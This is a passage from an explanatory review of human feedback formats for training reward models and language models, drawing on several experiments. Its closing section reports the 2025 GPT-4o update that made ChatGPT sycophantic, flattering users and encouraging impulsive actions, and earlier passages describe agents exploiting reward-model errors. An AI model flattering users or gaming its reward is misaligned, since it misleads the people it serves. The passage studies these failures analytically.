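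Suppose an annotator wants only metric units and always writes in metric. The demonstrations fit both a rule that accepts only metric and a rule that accepts metric or imperial, so a learner that merely picks a rule consistent with the data may use imperial units on new prompts and get them all wrong. More demonstrations won't help, but a single "no" to an imperial answer would rule out the second rule. A real language model would probably continue in metric, so the example mainly shows that demonstrations don't guarantee success.

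Assuming that the annotator chooses evenly among all acceptable answers does not solve the problem. Suppose the true rule accepts 11 answers and a false rule accepts 10, with only one answer in common, and the annotator always writes that one. The false rule gives it a probability of 10 per cent, while the true rule gives it 9.1 per cent. The imitation loss therefore favours the false rule, more strongly with each further demonstration. A model that follows the false rule will be right only 10 per cent of the time.

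Joshi and colleagues avoid these failures by keeping a list of possible rules, all with equal weight at first. For each prompt, their learner does the following.

1. Give the answer with the most weight behind it, adding up the weights of all the rules that accept it.
2. Look at the demonstration, and eliminate every rule that rejects it.
3. Double the weight of each rule that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's own answer.

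If the demonstrations are always correct and the list of |R| candidate rules includes the true one, the learner makes at most log₂ |R| mistakes, even though nobody tells it whether its answers are right. With 1,024 rules, that is at most 10 mistakes, while a simple vote among the remaining rules could make more than 500.

The doubling in step 3 works because each mistake doubles the true rule's weight, while the total weight of all the rules never rises. The limit does not depend on the number of acceptable answers. Joshi and colleagues argue that this suits most uses of a language model, which needs to give one good answer rather than reproduce how often an annotator would choose each wording. Demonstrations can therefore contain enough information to learn a task even when ordinary imitation fails to extract it. The difficulty is that a language model has far too many possible reward functions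 to list.

### What a reward model can and cannot add

The experiments with 13 parameters used an answer key to decide each reward automatically, and the other language-model experiments in this comparison also relied on checkable answers. Using an answer key costs almost nothing, whereas a person would need 750 hours to judge the 90,000 attempts at 30 seconds each, and would make mistakes. The key also defined a correct answer in advance, so nobody had to discover what people wanted. The results therefore don't show that yes-or-no judgements from people would teach a model more than demonstrations from the same people.

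When there is no answer key, developers usually train a reward model on human comparisons or rankings and use it to score the language model's outputs. This scoring cannot add information about people's preferences, no matter how many outputs are scored or how many decimal places each score has. People's preferences shape their comparisons, which are used to train the reward model, whose scores are then used to train the language model. Each stage depends on the preferences only through the stage before it, so by the data processing inequality, no stage can contain more information about them than the one before.

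A reward model trained on InstructGPT's rankings could produce a billion scores, but together they could carry no more information about the annotators' preferences than the rankings did, which was at most 613,000 bits. A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, so its scores may also reflect what it learned about people from text, but producing more scores doesn't add to that knowledge either.

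The same limit applies when a reward model picks outputs for a language model to imitate. In Llama 3's training, the reward model chose the best of up to 30 answers. The chosen answer might have 1,000 tokens, each providing a training signal, but the choice conveys at most log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits about the reward model's preferences.

Extra scores can still improve the language model a great deal, because they make existing information easier to use. If the reward model has learned from comparisons that people want up-to-date names, its scores for answers about other countries train the language model to apply that preference there. Zhao notes that a learner with limited computing power can extract more information from one data set than from another, even when both hold the same total information.

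The reward model's scores cannot correct its mistakes. If several annotators misread different answers, their errors tend to average out, but a reward model that wrongly favours long answers will favour them in all its scores. In the comparison version of Jia and colleagues' theorem, the error falls as the number of human comparisons rises, and the formula does not include the number of outputs scored later. Reducing that error requires new human comparisons, preferably of the long answers the language model has learned to write.

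## Testing whether the format changes the trained model

Formats that carry different amounts of information may still produce equally good models, so researchers have to train models on each format and compare the results. Which format produces the best model can depend on whether they give each format the same number of annotations, the same amount of annotator time or the same number of training examples.

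Suppose a comparison takes 30 seconds, a ranking of four answers takes three minutes and a correction takes four minutes. The developer splits each ranking into six pairs and stores each comparison or correction as one pair. Suppose also that each comparison raises the trained model's test score by 0.01 points, each ranking by 0.05 and each correction by 0.04, and that these gains add up.

| Held constant | Gain from comparisons | Gain from rankings | Gain from corrections |
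|---|---|---|---|
| 100 annotations | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 hours of annotator time | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 300 training examples | 3 | 2.5 | 12 |

Each format does best in one row of the table. The row for time is the relevant one for a developer who pays annotators by the hour. The row for annotations matters more if people will tolerate only a few interruptions. Holding the number of examples constant helps a researcher tell whether a format does well because its examples are better or because it produces more of them.

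Some tests hold none of the three constant. *MAVRL* used a fixed budget for each environment, but the grid world's budget was 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration. The budget for a spacecraft-landing task was 32 demonstrations and 256 annotations of every other kind. If one format beats another under these budgets, the difference in quantity may be the reason.

### Six simulated formats in ten environments

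*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, by Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, compared six simulated feedback formats, holding the number of annotations constant. Four were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations. The other two are less common. A description scores a cluster of similar situations and actions, and a descriptive preference compares two such clusters. The ten environments were six simulated bodies learning to move, one robot arm and three driving tasks. The test had four steps.

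1. Collect short segments of behaviour, up to 50 steps long, from agents at different stages of training.
2. Generate feedback on 10,000 segments or 10,000 clusters, and repeat this to make five data sets.
3. Train a reward model on the feedback from one format.
4. Train a new agent using only the reward model's scores, and measure how much true reward it earns.

With error-free feedback, agents matched the experts in three environments. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally did best, and other formats often equalled or beat comparisons, but the results varied widely between environments.

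| Environment | Main results |
|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Agents coped well with noisy feedback, and combining all six formats worked as well as the best single one |
| Hopper | Agents coped well with noisy feedback |
| Walker2d | Combining all six formats worked no better than the average single one |
| Swimmer | Agents did much worse than with the true reward, and demonstrations were the best format |
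| Ant | Agents did much worse than with the true reward, even when the learned reward matched it closely |
| Humanoid | Agents came close to the experts, even when the learned reward matched the true one poorly |
| Robot arm and driving | Reward-model training was more variable than in the other six |

The success of descriptions is unsurprising given how the researchers generated them. A data set of 10,000 segments contains up to 500,000 steps, so each cluster covered about 50 steps on average. Each cluster's score was the average true reward of its steps, a precise number, whereas a rating from 1 to 10 provides at most 3.32 bits. A person would find it hard to give such a precise score to an abstract cluster of joint angles and movements, and Metz and colleagues accept that descriptions would be difficult to collect.

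The ranking of the formats also depended on the amount of data. All six did worse with fewer annotations, but the drop was relatively small for comparisons and noticeable for ratings and descriptions. This test may have been unfair to ratings and descriptions, because the researchers set the rating scale and the clusters using the full data set before removing annotations.

To simulate mistakes, they added random noise to the true rewards before generating the feedback, so preferences between options with similar rewards were the most likely to flip. For demonstrations, they added noise to the recorded positions and actions. As the noise increased, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons moved much further from the true reward than those learned from descriptions. Agents were often less affected than the reward models. Moderate noise even improved some agents, especially those trained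 on corrections, perhaps because it kept the reward model from overfitting to tiny differences.

Equal noise is a convenient assumption, but Ghosal and colleagues' participants made far more mistakes when demonstrating than when comparing.

### Why a more accurate reward may not train a better agent

Metz and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how closely a learned reward matched the true one and how well the resulting agent performed. Ant and Humanoid are the clearest examples, and they show opposite patterns.

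A likely reason is that the researchers measured the match on segments similar to the training data. Training pushes the agent toward whatever scores highest, which can lead it into situations the data never covered, where the reward model may be badly wrong. Conversely, a large error in the reward model does no harm if the best action stays the same. Information gain is a limited predictor of performance for the same reasons.

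Combining formats also had mixed results. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each format, put the models' scores on a common scale and averaged them, either equally or with more weight on the models that were more certain. Neither version was reliably better than the best single format.

In an earlier trial on HalfCheetah with feedback on single steps, every pair of formats that excluded corrections did better than either format alone. Corrections were the worst format in that trial, and including them tended to make the combination worse. This is a weakness of averaging, which gives a poor reward model as much influence as a good one. A learner that weighted the annotations by their reliability and combined them in a single belief might do better.

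### What the simulated experts leave out

Ratings, comparisons and descriptions came directly from the true reward in these simulations, while corrections and demonstrations came from expert agents. For each segment, the researchers reset the simulation to the segment's starting point and had four experts attempt it from there. They kept the best attempt if it received a higher reward than the original. The experts were imperfect and uneven, with scores in Walker2d ranging from 3,717 to 5,860.

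This kind of correction replaces the whole segment with the best behaviour available. People usually correct only part of what a robot does, so the results are weak evidence of how useful human corrections would be.

The demonstrations were the same expert segments paired with random behaviour, and such pairs may not help a reward model tell good behaviour from excellent behaviour. Using different rejected behaviour could change how demonstrations compare with other formats.

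The study is good evidence that comparisons are not always the best format for training an agent. It doesn't show which format a developer should buy, because people would take far longer to give 10,000 demonstrations than 10,000 comparisons.

### Teaching a robot arm with six interactions

Mehta and Losey varied the mix of formats while keeping the learning method and the number of interactions constant. Fifteen simulated people taught a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee, either close to a table or without passing over a laptop. Each person had six interactions, split evenly among the formats in the mix. The seven mixes were demonstrations, corrections and comparisons, each alone and in every combination. The researchers measured the regret of the path the robot learned.

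The combination of all three formats had significantly lower regret than each of the other six combinations (p < 0.05). Corrections alone, and corrections with demonstrations, also did better than the rest. Mehta and Losey attribute this to timing, since the robot received all the demonstrations before its first update but updated its reward model after each correction, so the next correction could address whatever was still wrong. Some of the advantage of corrections may therefore come from the updates between them, which could also be used with other formats.

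The learning method also mattered. Given the same six demonstrations, a method that copies the person's actions directly had lower regret than Mehta and Losey's method.

This complicates their study with real people. Fifteen participants, five for each of three tasks, taught the arm using four learning methods in turn, with six interactions each time.

| Method | Feedback from each person |
|---|---|
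| Mehta and Losey's | 2 demonstrations, 2 corrections, 2 comparisons |
| Behaviour cloning, which copies actions | 6 demonstrations |
| AIRL, which infers a reward from demonstrations | 6 demonstrations |
| A method designed for Atari games | 2 demonstrations, 4 comparisons |

Mehta and Losey's method had lower regret than all three alternatives when the robot had to keep its distance from the person. In the other two tasks, it was significantly better than AIRL and the Atari method but not than behaviour cloning. Participants thought it learned better than the others but didn't find it significantly easier to teach. They preferred it to AIRL and the Atari method, though these also took over 15 minutes to teach and train, compared with about 10 for Mehta and Losey's method and behaviour cloning.

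The study changed the learning method and the feedback together, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from mixing formats. The simulation is better evidence of that, but its teachers had access to the true reward function. Neither test held the annotator's time constant, and guiding a robot arm through a whole task takes more effort than choosing between two paths.

### More bits from a slider

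A slider lets people show how much better one option is than another. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) tested a slider with people that had 21 positions, from a strong preference for one path to a strong preference for the other. Each response can therefore carry up to 4.39 bits, while a choice between two paths that also allows the answer "about equal" can carry up to 1.58.

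They model the slider's position as proportional to the difference in reward, plus random noise, until the difference is large enough for the person to push the slider to the end. This threshold may vary between people, so the learner estimates it along with the reward function.

The researchers first simulated a driving task, with 284 runs per method. After 20 questions chosen by information gain, the alignment between the learned and true reward weights was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with comparisons, where 1 is a perfect match. The driving differed much less, as the slider's learned reward produced the best available behaviour and the one learned from comparisons produced behaviour that earned 97 per cent as much reward.

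They then ran two studies in which people taught a robot to serve a drink by watching videos of its possible paths and answering 10 questions per method. The first study had 18 participants and the second had 14. In the first, they chose questions at random for both formats and also tested the slider with questions chosen by information gain. In the second, they used information gain for both formats.

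| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Predicting 10 further slider responses | Slider better in both studies (p < 0.001) |
| Participants' ratings of the robot's final path | No significant difference between formats |
| Ease of answering | Comparisons slightly easier (p < 0.01) |
| How well people could express their preferences | No significant difference between formats |

The slider's advantage in prediction may be partly due to the test, since a learner trained on slider responses has seen how each person uses the slider. The extra information made no measurable difference to people's ratings of the final path, which are closer to what a user would care about. There were only 120 paths to choose from, so a rough idea of someone's preferences may have been enough to find a good one. Wilde and colleagues suggest that more complex tasks may be needed to show a difference.

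### Asking for approval or waiting for it

Even within one format, the timing of the request can change what people reveal. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put people in a virtual workshop where they sorted crates alongside a robot. Participants used a pop-up to indicate, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whether the robot had kept enough distance from others. For some, the pop-up appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt, while the others opened it whenever they wanted.

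The researchers analysed 44 people, after excluding four who gave no feedback.

| | System asked | User chose when |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 23 |
| Average responses per person | 9.22 | 5.24 |
| Average share of positive responses | 93% | 78% |

The extra requests did not noticeably increase mental effort or the time spent on each response. But the feedback that people chose to give was more closely related to the sense of safety they reported in a questionnaire afterwards. The estimated difference was 1.0 on the model's log-odds scale, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.13 to 1.9. The evidence that this feedback also tracked how close the robot came to colliding with the person was weaker (0.16, interval from −0.01 to 0.35).

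Fewer responses don't necessarily carry less information. When the system asked, 93 per cent of responses were positive, so each carried at most 0.37 bits. When the user chose, 78 per cent were positive, so each carried up to 0.76 bits. Multiplying by the average number of responses gives rough maximums of 3.4 bits per person when the system asked and 4.0 when the user chose.

The experiment was not a general test of scheduled requests. The pop-up appeared just after the robot had completed a delivery, which may have encouraged approval. The pop-up's question was also a poor way to detect discomfort, because the robot stopped automatically before a collision and its distance was therefore always "sufficient" to avoid one. Excluding people who gave no feedback is another problem, since a system that waits for users to respond would learn nothing from them.

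Coroiu and colleagues found a difference in the feedback, but they did not train a robot on either set of responses, so they have not yet shown a difference in a trained system.

### Scores and comparisons of the same answers

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether scoring and comparing language-model answers lead to the same preferences. People and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored answers from 1 to 7, one at a time, and separately compared the same answers in pairs. The researchers then checked whether the answer with the higher score had also won the comparison, using 500 pairs judged by people and 42,000 judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

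| Result | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and comparison agree | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| One gives a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| They give opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two formats disagreed almost 60 per cent of the time, but about three quarters of the human disagreements involved a tie. Different people also disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's comparisons with the majority view of three others and found 62.7 per cent agreement, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Scoring the table's human results the same way gives 63.1 per cent agreement between formats. The two checks aren't perfectly matched, but they suggest that much of the disagreement between formats may be ordinary variation between judgements rather than an effect of the format.

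The researchers also trained one reward model on the scores and another on the comparisons, using only GPT-3.5-Turbo's feedback. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. People then judged the chosen answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate.

| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on comparisons |
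|---|---|---|
| By comparing them | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| By scoring them | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

Comparisons were clearly ahead in one evaluation and slightly behind in the other. A test that uses the same format for training and evaluation may therefore favour that format.

The meaning of "equal data" is also unclear here. The researchers collected 24,600 scores for $150 and 46,500 comparisons for $600. About 47 per cent of the comparisons were ties, which they dropped before training, and this would leave roughly 24,600 pairs. The two formats had nearly the same number of training examples, but the comparisons took almost twice as many annotations and cost four times as much.

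*AIR* (2025) found that when the annotator is a language model, having it score each answer separately produced better models than using comparisons or complex guidelines. It also found that a more accurate judge's feedback doesn't always produce a better model. Two judges each scored four answers per prompt, and the researchers turned the scores into pairs for training. The first judge scored 94.3 on a standard test of reward models and the second scored 84.0, but the second judge's feedback produced the better model, by an average of 1.4 points.

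### Turning highlighted text into corrections

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) measured annotator time as well as the trained model's quality. Four annotators compared pairs of long answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, highlighted the parts they liked or disliked, and explained why. The same model then revised each disliked part in turn.

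The comparison alone took 419 seconds on average, and the full task took 455. Annotators had to read both answers carefully either way, so the highlights added only 9 per cent to the time. A comparison produces one training pair, while the full task can produce an average of 10.4, including one for each revision.

The researchers trained versions of the model on different kinds of pair, and people compared the versions' answers to 40 new prompts. The table gives Elo ratings, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time.

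| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 1383 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and first revision | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer and final revision | 277 | 1612 |
| Sample of the step-by-step revisions | 277 | 1620 |
| All step-by-step revisions | 1,303 | 1634 |

The sample of 277 step-by-step revisions controls for the number of pairs. Training on it worked almost as well as training on the full set and much better than training on 277 comparisons, so the extra pairs explain little of the improvement. The content of the revisions is a better explanation, because they can introduce answers better than any the model would normally write, and each one targets a problem that a person identified.

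The human evaluation was small (263 judgements) and could not reliably distinguish the different kinds of revision. The versions trained on revisions also first learned to imitate the final revised answers, and they used a different loss from the version trained on comparisons. Imitation alone gave no improvement (a rating of 1377), but the change of loss may have contributed. CH-Wang and colleagues caution against judging a format by its number of pairs.

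### Thumbs-up data and the sycophantic GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the problem.

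OpenAI therefore described thumbs data, in an early assessment, as a probable contributor but not the sole cause. Its account includes no results from training the same update without the thumbs reward. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

An invented example shows how adding a useful reward can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the primary reward, but the flattering answer scores 0.6 points higher on the thumbs reward. With equal weights, the honest answer's total is 0.4 points higher. If the thumbs reward has twice the weight, the flattering answer's total is 0.2 points higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

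The case does not show that binary feedback is worse than comparisons. Users who approve of flattering answers might also choose them over honest ones, and OpenAI did not test the same users with another format.

The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which suggested that people liked it. It had no release test specifically for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the signals from users were positive.
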